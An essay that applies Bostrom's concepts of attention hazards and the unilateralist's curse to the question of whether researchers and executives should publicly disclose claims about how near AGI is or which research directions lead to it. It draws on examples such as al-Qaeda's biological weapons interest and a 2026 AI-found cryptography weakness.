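# Attention hazards and the unilateralist's curse in disclosing insights about AGI

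## The decision to speak or stay silent about AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Some people who study or build AI believe that AGI is near, or that a certain line of research leads to it, and must decide whether to say so publicly. For example, an engineer may have seen results inside a company that convince her AGI is a year away, or a university researcher may have noticed a method that everyone else has missed. A public statement reaches governments, safety researchers, and competitors at once, so it could help the first two prepare but also encourage competitors to hurry.

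Two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues bear on the decision. An attention hazard is the risk that someone creates by drawing attention to an idea or data, even if they are already public. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency of a group to act too often when any one member can act alone. The original examples are mostly about weapons, viruses and the climate, so the implications for AGI take some work to see.

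### What counts as AGI, and when people expect it

The definition above is one of many, so a claim that AGI is near means little unless the speaker defines the term. OpenAI's charter describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In February 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, used "generally smarter than humans" instead, according to the newsletter enlightenedspectator. The newsletter also cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has spoken of "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". A system that made those profits but was very poor at learning a new trade would meet the Microsoft definition but not Hassabis's. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable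 Intelligence* (2026) rejects most of the popular definitions, partly on the ground that human abilities are not general either, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes the definition closest to an exam. It defines AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and divides this into ten equally weighted abilities taken from a standard psychological model of human cognition. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. These scores are too old to describe today's systems, but they show how much the result depends on the scoring scheme. A model that was perfect at everything else but could store no new memories would score only 90%.

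Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, sees memory differently. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), he called it a detail whether a system keeps its memories in its parameters or in a scratchpad, so long as it can learn from its user and adapt. So two well-informed people could agree on everything a model does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) identifies a similar gap in the well-educated-adult definition, which leaves open whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when somebody prompts it.

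Musser reported in Scientific American's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but still lacks essential faculties by others. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI came with language models, because mastering language opened an unlimited range of tasks. Joscha Bach, an early champion of the term AGI, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet first.

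An AI timeline is an estimate of when AGI, or some other level of ability, will arrive. People often quote a single date, although an estimate should spread probability over many years. People also revise their timelines. In 2025 Altman said he would be very surprised if there were no models by 2030 that could do things people cannot, as Fortune (2025) reported. By August 2026 he estimated that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by that December, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026). Part of this apparent shift of several years comes from a change of milestone, since doing what people cannot do is arguably a higher bar than AGI. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, normally avoids the subject because it finds timeline talk "so ill defined and unaccountable".

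### Two kinds of claim

A proximity claim is a public statement that AGI is likely to arrive soon. Brockman made one when he told Stratechery that "we're into the AGI era now", just as OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who heads the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and announced that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) noted that neither of them gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. It makes sense to treat "it is here" as the extreme case of "it is near", because a listener who believes either one has the same reasons to act. OpenAI made a much drier proximity claim when it wrote that by March 2028 AI systems, working alongside its own researchers, may do a significant fraction of its research.

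A direction claim is a public statement that a particular line of research is likely to lead to much more capable AI. The mathematician Alan Turing made a famous one in 1950. He thought it was too hard to write rules for every possible conversation, and proposed building a "child machine" that could learn from a teacher's rewards and punishments. Greg Brockman, who later co-founded OpenAI, read the paper more than half a century after it came out, when he was starting to program. It impressed him so much that he went looking for AI research at university, but his professors showed him hand-coded grammar, which he thought would never scale. This is one man's recollection and can't establish that Turing's paper brought AGI any closer, but it shows that a direction claim can still influence someone decades after publication, even with nearly all of the engineering left to do. Academics make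 such claims routinely, sometimes in the title. For example, the full title of *Toward General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes the phrase "Beyond Next-Token Prediction to Cognitive Architectures".

People who hear a proximity claim, that AGI is near, learn that it may be worth hurrying, but not what to build. They can learn where to put their effort from a direction claim, that a certain method works, however far off AGI is. In his interview, Brockman made a proximity claim by talking openly about the AGI era, but he avoided making a direction claim by declining to discuss Astra's internal design. Ordinary commercial secrecy is enough to explain his refusal, without assuming any concern for safety.

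In practice the two overlap. Brockman also volunteered that Astra was the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 specialised AI chips, and called the result a huge step forward. A competitor could reasonably take that as a hint that even larger training runs still produce better models. He added that letting models write notes to themselves had gone "unreasonably far". This is a small claim about which research direction is promising, and his interviewer had already brought up the method.

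### How true information can do harm

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. He set aside lies and mistakes because the damage they do is obvious. He aimed to catalogue the ways knowledge can hurt people, and he left open how common those harms are and how they compare with the benefits of knowing things.

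Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, which makes it awkward to apply to AGI because a speaker seldom knows whether her claim is true. If she says that AGI is two years away and is wrong, competitors may cut corners for nothing. That harm is real but falls outside the definition. A mistaken claim about which research direction leads to AGI may even slow development, by leading other developers to pursue an approach that fails. Anyone deciding whether to speak has to weigh the possible effects of being wrong as well as those of being right.

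Much of the worry is about a race in which companies or states compete to build AGI first and become less cautious. Managers who believe that their nearest rival is two years behind have time for another six months of testing, but they may skip it if they believe the gap is two months. A public claim can change that belief overnight, even if the technology hasn't changed. Fortune credits OpenAI's release of ChatGPT with having "kicked off the AI arms race". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. His need to say so suggests that the pressure exists.

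The stakes depend on how dangerous AGI would be. Bostrom thought in 2011 that an AI with general reasoning powers beyond those of humans would pose an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival or its whole future. Someone who thinks AGI will be an ordinary technology has much less reason to worry about hastening it or to warn others about it.

### Who speaks and who listens

Staff at AI companies know the most about unreleased systems, but their money and reputations tend to depend on what people believe about those systems. Academics are expected to publish promising research directions as part of their job. Forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive and how likely it is, usually from public evidence. Officials may have seen information that companies share only with governments, and other governments will study whatever those officials say.

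The audience is just as mixed. Rival developers listen for evidence of each other's progress and approaches. Investors do too, and Musser writes that the term AGI has steered trillions of dollars in investment. Governments may respond with regulation or with a national programme to build AGI first. Safety researchers need to know which kinds of system to study, and the public has an interest in a technology that could take over much of its work. A speaker can choose which of these groups to tell only if she talks in private instead of publishing.

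Speaking publicly about AGI can warn people, as Hassabis did in July 2026 when he called for "urgent action" in the "precious window before AGI arrives", in the words of TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*. It can also help institutions prepare. OpenAI wants an organisation that would let the world act together, including by slowing the most advanced development when necessary, but governments seem unlikely to agree to that if the companies keep quiet about what is coming. Speaking also lets others correct mistaken beliefs, which they cannot do if those beliefs are kept private. Within a week of Astra's release, the AGI Society had compared the model's results with a long list of proposed tests, and Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) included responses from Australian specialists.

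However, a claim that AGI is near can speed up a race to build it, and a claim about which approach leads there can save rivals time. A laboratory that has a hundred plausible ideas but can afford to test only ten gains a great deal from learning which one worked elsewhere.

### Ten researchers with the same idea

Suppose that ten researchers at different institutions independently notice the same promising idea, such as an inexpensive way for a model to keep learning after its training ends. None of them knows about the others, though each may suspect that others exist. All ten want what is best for the world, and each weighs the people that publishing would help against how much it would speed up a race to AGI. The question is hard, so their answers differ slightly. Nine conclude, some of them narrowly, that publishing would do more harm than good. The tenth narrowly concludes the opposite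 and posts a short paper, which makes the idea available to everyone.

The outcome is the same as if all ten had voted to publish. The nine who kept quiet achieved nothing by it, and they may never learn that anyone else kept quiet too.

Deciding whether to disclose an insight about AGI is an example of what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call a unilateralist situation, in which any one member of a group can bring about or block an outcome that affects everyone. Their opening example is very similar. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think it too dangerous to publish, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon spread widely. In the paper's model, nobody is selfish or biased for or against publishing, and publication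 has the same value whoever does it. People make errors in estimating that value, some too high and some too low, and the person with the most favourable estimate decides for everyone.

In practice, the researcher who publishes gets the credit, which gives her a reason to find the arguments for publication convincing. The ten have probably read the same papers, so they may share the same mistakes. And if ten people have had an idea, an eleventh may soon have it too, in which case silence would delay its spread only a little.

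Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice in 1939, when he noticed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons than it takes to start the process and saw that a chain reaction could produce an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that scientists elsewhere were running similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell no one, and Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that others made the same choice. After war broke out, Rotblat feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, because he decided he had overestimated the German threat. He had wanted the best for the world throughout, but his estimate of the threat had changed. Bostrom and colleagues say it is perhaps too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

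The example fits direction claims better than proximity claims. A new idea is mostly either public or not, whereas one more person saying that AGI is near may add little when OpenAI's president has already said so on the record. An engineer who could cite unpublished results would add more, because she would be providing evidence.

One of the ten researchers can undo the silence of the other nine, but not every disclosure does so. A vague hint might teach competitors nothing, and a paper that nobody reads changes little. Under a rule of deference, each researcher would follow the group's judgment about disclosure whatever she believed. The ten can't easily take a vote, since they don't know who the others are and asking around might give the idea away. Even if they could, the rule would silence the tenth researcher when she was right as well as when she was wrong.

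## What an attention hazard is

The tenth researcher's paper discloses an idea that had not been published anywhere else, but most talk about AGI reveals nothing new. People repeat a forecast, praise a paper that has been online for years, or hint that something interesting is going on at work. Bostrom introduced the concept of an attention hazard to explain how such talk can do harm even when the information is already out.

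### Modes and effects

Bostrom first sorts information hazards by how the information is conveyed, and lists six modes. His examples come mostly from weapons and daily life, so the table applies the modes to AI.

| Mode | What creates the risk | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | Someone leaks a company's training code |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, without the details | A researcher mentions over dinner that a certain kind of memory works |
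| Attention hazard | Pointing at an idea or data, even if already public | The head of a laboratory praises a forgotten paper |
| Template hazard | A model that others copy | A rival imitates the way a successful company organises its research |
| Signaling hazard | What a statement or action reveals about the person behind it | An engineer at a leading company stops paying into her pension |
| Evocation hazard | A vivid way of putting something | A gripping story about the power of AGI stirs a politician who ignored the dry report |

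Data, idea and attention hazards matter most for disclosures about AGI. Bostrom's example of an idea hazard is the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Creating an attention hazard takes even less, because pointing out especially potent information that is already "known" is enough. Bostrom puts "known" in quotation marks, presumably because an idea can be in a library for years without reaching anyone who would use it.

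Bostrom also sorts hazards by the harm they do. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor learns something and grows stronger at our expense, without meaning us any harm. An enemy hazard is the same risk from someone who does mean us harm, as in war. A development hazard is the risk that progress in some field gives people new abilities that do damage through accidents or misuse, whoever gets them first. It doesn't depend on any existing rivalry, and Bostrom counts AI among the fields where it could happen. A single remark can create all three hazards. If an engineer reveals a way to train much better models, her employer may lose its lead, a hostile government may gain on hers, and everyone may get dangerous AI sooner.

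Information can be hazardous to one party without being bad for the world. Bostrom notes that a criminal faces an information hazard when the police might learn where he is, though the rest of us benefit if they do. Losing a trade secret likewise hurts a company but may not hurt the world. Someone deciding for the world's sake should worry about a competitor catching up mainly because competitors in a closer race may be less careful.

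Bostrom also doubts that the leader in an arms race always gains by developing weapons faster. Suppose a country can keep its weapons secret only until it is about one generation ahead of its enemy. Introducing new generations more quickly would then leave its lead unchanged, and both countries would reach more destructive weapons sooner. He was writing about armies, but the same could hold for AI companies if their rivals always catch up within a year or so.

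### Why pointing helps

Someone who wants to do harm has countless options, most of which would fail or achieve little. Bostrom calls finding the effective ones "a vast search task". Anyone who draws attention to a few especially effective options shortens the search, even if all of them were already published. For example, if a country's experts talk mostly about defending against viruses, an enemy may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives. The better defenders identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an attacker.

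The searcher does not have to be hostile, because a laboratory with more ideas than it can test has the same problem. How much a pointer helps depends on how many options there were and how reliable the pointer is.

Pointing adds risk only if the listener would not have looked there anyway and can do something about it. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) concludes from this that if the only people to worry about are few and highly skilled, it is fairly safe to share ideas that are easy to discover, since they probably have them already. If they are many and unskilled, most of them may never find even an easy idea on their own. The companies that can afford to train the largest AI models are few and very skilled, so telling them something obvious probably changes little. But even these companies can't try every idea they read about, so they still have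 to choose which ones to pursue.

Bostrom suggests that the amount of "buzz" around an idea is one sign of how much merit it has, but another of his examples shows that this sign is not very reliable. Hundreds of fans are driving to a music festival and reach a junction where vandals have wrecked the signs. Each driver vaguely remembers the way, with a two-in-three chance of being right. The first two turn right. The third remembers turning left, but he reckons there is a one-in-three chance that his own memory is wrong and only a one-in-nine chance that both drivers ahead of him are wrong. He turns right too, and so does everybody behind him. AI companies watch each other in much the same way, so if the first two to adopt a method were mistaken, attention could lead the whole field to repeat their mistake.

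### What al-Zawahiri wrote

The best-documented case comes from al-Qaeda. On 15 April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, wrote to Muhammad Atif, the head of the group's military committee, about a book he had been reading on biological weapons. He wrote that the weapons were extremely dangerous, but that al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by constantly warning how easy they were to make. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, quotes the message from an article by the journalist Alan Cullison. The two men started a small weapons programme in May 1999.

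This is very close to the mechanism that Bostrom described twelve years later, and it comes from one of the people who made the decision, though it is only one document. Cullison came across it after he needed a new computer and bought two in Kabul, which thieves had taken from al-Qaeda's central office the night before the city fell in 2001, according to his account, quoted by ArtsJournal (2004). One of them, used mainly by al-Zawahiri, held nearly a thousand text documents. It seems unlikely that anyone forged all of those to plant one remark, so the message is good evidence of what al-Zawahiri told a colleague.

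It is weaker evidence of why al-Qaeda acted, because al-Zawahiri was making the case for a project, and a weapon the enemy fears is easier to argue for. George Tenet, then the CIA director, traced the group's interest to the cult Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. The two accounts could both be true, since the attack also alarmed Western officials, who then gave the warnings. Al-Zawahiri did not say whose warnings he meant, but he may have meant a 1997 television appearance by William Cohen, then the US defence secretary. In 1998 bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, so the group was already looking when al-Zawahiri wrote. That fits Bostrom's account quite well, since the warnings need only have given al-Qaeda a better idea of where to look, not the wish to kill large numbers of people.

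The message can't show that al-Qaeda would have missed the idea if everyone had kept quiet, which is hard to believe after the Tokyo attack. It also can't show how often warnings backfire, because enemies who ignore a warning have no reason to write a memo about it, and journalists rarely obtain the files of those who take up the idea. Al-Qaeda's files also wouldn't record the good that the same warnings did, such as improving defences.

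Al-Qaeda's programme made no progress for years, partly because the weapons were much harder to make than the warnings implied. If the warnings were wrong about this, part of what attracted al-Zawahiri was false, and the best real example of an attention hazard doesn't quite fit a definition that covers only true information.

Lewis and colleagues mention a similar case among states. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that those powers thought the weapons were useful, and started its own programme. The paper gives the case one sentence and cites no document as direct as al-Zawahiri's.

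### Cases that are hard to place

One way to tell the modes apart is by what listeners learn that they could not have found in any public source. If they learn new specifics, the disclosure is a data hazard, and if they learn a new general insight, it is an idea hazard. If they learn nothing new about the subject and only rank its possibilities differently, it is an attention hazard.

By this test, repeating a published result can create an attention hazard but no other kind. A blogger who explains a two-year-old paper to readers who would never have opened it may create some risk, while the fiftieth article about a famous result creates hardly any.

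The purest case of an attention hazard is a famous person endorsing an obscure paper. The paper was already public, but now thousands of people will read it. Praise from a retired professor mostly draws attention to the paper. But if the head of research at a leading AI company praises it, rivals may also suspect that her team has tried the method and found that it works. That inference is a signaling hazard, and if it is right, the rivals have learned something that nobody had published.

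Bostrom treats a demonstration that something is possible as an idea hazard. Once one country had exploded a nuclear bomb, others knew that such a project could succeed, even if they didn't know how. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) is a recent example. In July, its researchers used an AI model to find new attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review (Birch, *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*, 2026). Anthropic also described its attacks, so it revealed more than the fact that they were possible. But that fact is useful on its own. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt in which a researcher complained that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try". One remark is weak evidence, but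 people also abandon problems they think are impossible.

Forecasts are the most awkward case, because nobody yet knows whether they are true. In an example from Bostrom, Bob believes everything in a certain scripture, which, unknown to him, commands people to drink sea water. Someone who tells Bob about the passage harms him, even though it is true that the scripture contains the command. Similarly, it can be true that a respected researcher expects AGI by 2028, even if AGI is decades away. Competitors who trust her will hurry when they learn what she expects.

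A sincere forecast can be an information hazard even if it turns out wrong. If the forecaster used only public evidence, the forecast is mainly an attention hazard, because it gets people to take that evidence seriously. If listeners suspect that she has seen private evidence inside a company, it is also a signaling hazard. A forecast she doesn't believe falls outside the definition of an information hazard, although it may do just as much damage.

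### A discovery without its content

In December 2026, many people learned that a discovery existed, but very few learned what it was. On 2 December, the US Office of the National Cyber Director, National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency disclosed in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that on the same day the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. The NSA did not name the companies or the algorithms at risk. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private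 warnings*, took its request as a sign of breakthroughs not yet made public.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models and had reported them to the government. They said they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

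The companies avoided a data hazard by withholding the methods. The announcement was mainly an idea hazard because, like a demonstration, it let skilled attackers know there was a real weakness to find, although they had to take the officials' word for it. It was also an attention hazard, since the algorithms are public and the warning gave people a reason to study them again. Finally, it was a signaling hazard, which may matter most in a race to AGI, because competitors learned from it how good the unreleased models were at mathematics.

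"Some cryptography" is a vague pointer, but within a week *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today's Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the weakness was in elliptic curve cryptography, which protects much web browsing and messaging. The newspaper's sources also said that Anthropic had known since at least October and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November. If OpenAI's researchers had already been told that there was something to find, this would be a real instance of a hint shortening a search, but the companies say only that they found the weaknesses separately.

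The argument for announcing anything was that defenders could act without knowing the flaw. The new standards rest on different mathematics, so a bank can switch to them without learning what is wrong with the old ones. The announcement therefore gives the bank a complete remedy while giving an attacker only a hint. Lewis and colleagues recommend this kind of disclosure, so that good actors gain as much as possible compared with bad ones. This is harder with AGI, because officials who hear that an unnamed company has found an unnamed route to it have nothing obvious to switch to.

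Withholding the content also led to rumours. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, described an "information vacuum" that people filled with rumours, including that banks were days or weeks away from being vulnerable. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly. None of these reports describes an attacker using the hint, so for now the episode is better evidence of confusion than of harm.

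Secrecy can also keep mistakes from being found, as an earlier case from biology shows. In 2013 researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin but withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin seemed to work against it. Lewis and colleagues point out that this also kept most other laboratories from looking for a treatment. When some of them eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about how different the toxin was and whether antitoxins worked against it. Listeners likewise can't check an engineer's claim that AGI is a year away if she can't show anyone the results behind it.

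### When silence draws attention

Staying silent about an idea can also draw attention to it. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire, because an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

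The cryptographic discoveries attracted attention well before anyone announced them. In October Birch passed on an observation that cryptography was missing from OpenAI's list of 376 mathematics papers, and looked for evidence that AI could break the codes in use. If the New York Times has its dates right, OpenAI had not yet replicated the weakness, so the gap may have meant less than people thought, but it still led them to look in the right place. According to The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts*, employees then posted vaguely on social media, researchers claimed to have seen the findings, and cryptographers talked about them with alarm. Staff who hint at a secret like this reveal that it exists without helping anyone prepare.

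People notice that research is missing only if they expected to see it, as they did when fission researchers stopped publishing in the 1940s. A company that has never published its methods therefore reveals little by withholding the next one, while a company that publishes everything except work on a single topic draws attention to that topic. Lewis and colleagues argue that late secrecy can be worse than none, because a public dispute over whether to release a result draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches the experts fear. They would rather have researchers consider the danger before they start the work.

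Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is "no response", which means carrying on as though the hazard did not exist. The benefits of information may so far outweigh its harms that people still produce and share too little of it. He adds that secrecy has often served special interests, which is a fair warning about companies whose secrets are also worth a lot of money. Making exceptions to truthful reporting can also weaken the norm of truthfulness. Where some response is necessary, it can be milder than suppression. A researcher can put less effort into a worrying topic or present it more calmly. Sometimes the danger comes from knowing only part of the story, and the remedy is to say more, as Anthropic and OpenAI did after a week of rumours.

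## The unilateralist's curse and how far one careful person can avoid it

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how often someone in a well-meaning but uncoordinated group, like the ten researchers with the same idea, will publish something harmful. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

### The model

Suppose that publishing an idea would have some true value for the world, V*, which is positive if publication does more good than harm and negative if it does more harm. N people have the idea. None of them can observe V*, so each relies on an estimate, V* + d, where d is her own random error. The errors are independent, and each has a mean of zero, so nobody is biased for or against publication. Each person publishes if her estimate is above zero.

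If V* is negative, a person publishes by mistake when her error is larger than −V*, because only then does her estimate rise above zero. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. She stays silent with probability F(−V*). The idea stays secret only if all N people stay silent, and because their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that someone publishes is therefore:

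1 − F(−V*)^N

Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), with everything measured in units of its standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error. If V* = −1, the idea's harm is about the size of one person's typical error. F(1) is about 0.841, so one person alone publishes it 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that somebody publishes is 1 − F(1)^4, or 49.9%. (Bostrom and colleagues say it passes 50% at four people, which is very slightly too high.) The table gives this chance for this idea and two others.

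| People who have the idea | Slightly harmful (V* = −0.5) | Harmful (V* = −1) | Very harmful (V* = −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 77% | 50% | 9% |
| 5 | 84% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 98% | 82% | 21% |

As the group grows, the chance that someone discloses the idea approaches certainty, unless the idea is so bad that nobody could ever misjudge it enough to disclose it.

The middle column is the most worrying. With five people, slightly harmful ideas nearly always get out but do little damage, and very harmful ones seldom get out. Multiplying each idea's chance of getting out by its harm gives an average loss of 0.42 for the slightly harmful idea, 0.58 for the harmful one and 0.22 for the very harmful one. This pattern depends on the bell curve, in which huge errors are very rare. If people occasionally misjudge a danger completely, the worst ideas will get out more often than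 the table shows.

The group almost always publishes good ideas. If V* = +1, five people keep the idea secret only if all five underestimate it badly enough to think it harmful, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. So nearly all of the group's mistakes are harmful publications, even though no individual in it is biased.

That doesn't make universal silence a better policy. Suppose that good and bad ideas are equally common and that their values follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting on her own estimate then produces an average benefit of 0.28 per idea, compared with 0.40 for someone who always knew the true value. Ten people acting separately produce half as much as the one person, 0.14, which is still better than the zero produced by never publishing. If most ideas of this kind were harmful, the ten could easily do worse than if they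 never published.

### Oil leases, juries and committees

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. In the early 1970s, the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell noticed that companies that won US oil leases were earning surprisingly little from them (UNSW, *Dissecting the Nobel*, 2020). A field holds the same amount of oil whoever drills it, so the winner tended to be the company that had overestimated it most, which is what economists call the winner's curse. If bidders make unbiased estimates with normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by an average of about 1.2 standard deviations with five bidders and 1.5 with ten.

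The researcher who publishes is like the winning bidder, except that she is trying to benefit the world and not herself. Her position is also worse, because if her idea is harmful she may never find out, and most of the harm falls on other people. An oil company that overpays finds out when the wells produce less than expected, and it loses its own money.

The same errors do much less damage if a group decides by majority. The French mathematician Condorcet proved the first jury theorem in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. The theorem assumes that a group votes on a question with one right and one wrong answer, that every member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that the members are right or wrong independently of each other. The majority's chance of being right then increases with the (odd) number of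 members and approaches 100%.

For an idea with V* = −1, a majority of five people would favour publication only 3% of the time, but the chance that at least one of them publishes is 58%, even though they have the same information in both cases. Adding people makes the majority more reliable because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. But it also makes the most optimistic member more optimistic, and when people act separately, that member's judgement alone determines whether the idea is published.

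Economists had modelled the same arrangement before it was named the unilateralist's curse. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) studied organisations whose members share a goal but judge projects differently. In what they call a polyarchy, one member's approval is enough for the organisation to accept a project. They showed that if the number of approvals needed stays fixed, adding members makes an organisation more likely to accept any project, good or bad.

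Sah and Stiglitz also showed that the best number of approvals depends on how many of the projects are good. If almost all of them are, checking them wastes effort, and if many are bad, the organisation should require more agreement. Similarly, people who think most insights about AI speed up a dangerous race have much more reason to mind that any one person can publish them than people who think most are beneficial. The model can't be used to settle that disagreement, because it takes the value of each idea as given.

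### When one refusal is enough

In the spoiler case, any one member of a group can block something good. In an example Bostrom and colleagues take from Norse mythology, the god Baldr may leave the underworld only if everything in existence weeps for him. One giantess refuses, so he has to stay.

The same arithmetic applies when any one person can block a good proposal. If a proposal worth +1 needs the consent of five people, and each has a 16% chance of mistakenly thinking it harmful, there is a 58% chance that at least one blocks it. The United Nations Security Council has five permanent members, each of whom can veto most resolutions, so by this model even five public-spirited members would block many good resolutions. Real vetoes often serve national interests as well, but governments tend to defend them in terms of the common good. When the United States vetoed a resolution condemning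 Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

The curse doesn't always lead to too much disclosure. If any one of the leading AI companies can warn the public about AGI, the most eager one decides when to do it. But if they agreed to issue the warning only in a joint statement signed by all of them, it would have to wait for the most reluctant company and would probably come too late or not at all.

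### What the model takes for granted

In the model, everyone wants the same thing. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) note in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier version of the paper, that self-interest adds two more ways to go wrong. What is good for the person may be bad for the world, and she may also overestimate how good it is for her. Suppose credit for a discovery is worth half a unit to each researcher. Each is then as likely to publish an idea with V* = −1 as an impartial person would be to publish one with V* = −0.5, so the chance that at least one of ten publishes it rises from 82% to 98%.

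A disagreement about values doesn't fit the model. One researcher may care most about open science and another about avoiding a race. They could agree on all the consequences of publication and still make opposite choices. Neither has made an error, and there is no single V* for them to estimate.

The model also assumes that people are as likely to overestimate an idea's value as to underestimate it. If they are optimists, even one person may be likely to publish something very harmful, but that is a separate problem from the curse. If they are pessimists, the curse may partly correct their bias, because publication requires only one member of the group to be less pessimistic than the rest. Bostrom and colleagues think this may be rare. Even among pessimists, the chance that somebody publishes a harmful idea grows with the size of the group.

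The least realistic assumption is probably that the errors are independent. People who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake if something has influenced them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and shared circumstances among the possible influences. AI researchers share all of these. If half of the variance in each person's error comes from a shared source, the chance that one of ten publishes an idea with V* = −1 falls from 82% to 54%. If they all make exactly the same error, the chance is 16%, the same as for one person.

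Shared errors weaken the unilateralist's curse, but they also weaken Condorcet's theorem. If ten researchers who tend to make the same errors all think an idea is safe to publish, their agreement may be little better evidence than one researcher's opinion.

Another assumption is that publication has the same value whoever does it. But a careful author might leave out the most dangerous details or give safety researchers a month's notice, while a careless one posts everything at once. A researcher who expects a careless colleague to publish soon may therefore do best to publish first, even if she would prefer that nobody did. This reasoning is sometimes sound, but it is also convenient for anyone who wants the credit, so she should want good evidence that the colleague is about to publish.

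Bostrom and colleagues mostly had irreversible actions in mind, but they think the problem persists in a milder form when people can undo the action. Undoing it takes effort, and the harm may come before anyone notices it. If a forecaster withdraws her claim that AGI is near, some listeners will already have acted on it, and nobody can withdraw an idea once competitors have understood it.

Finally, the curse arises in the model even if nobody knows N or realizes that anyone else is in the same position. But someone who wants to correct for it needs at least a rough idea of how many others there are.

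### What an estimate is worth if everyone else chose silence

The economist Robert Wilson showed why rational bidders, wary of the winner's curse, tend to offer less than their own best estimate of what an object is worth, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020). Because winning would mean that everyone else had estimated the oil field's value lower, a sensible bidder bases her bid on what the field would be worth if she won.

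A researcher can similarly ask what publication would be worth if her estimate were the most favourable and everybody else had chosen silence. She should ask this even though she may not know what the others have chosen, because her decision matters only if nobody else publishes. Otherwise, the idea becomes public whatever she does. If the others do stay silent, then everyone else who weighed up publishing decided against it, and she should take that into account.

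Bostrom and colleagues calculated how much more cautious this should make her. They assumed that the values of ideas and the errors in estimating them are independent and both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They also assumed that everyone knows this, knows how many people are deciding, and publishes only if their own estimate is above the same threshold. The best threshold is zero for one person, 0.54 for two, and 1 for four. The same calculation gives about 1.5 for ten.

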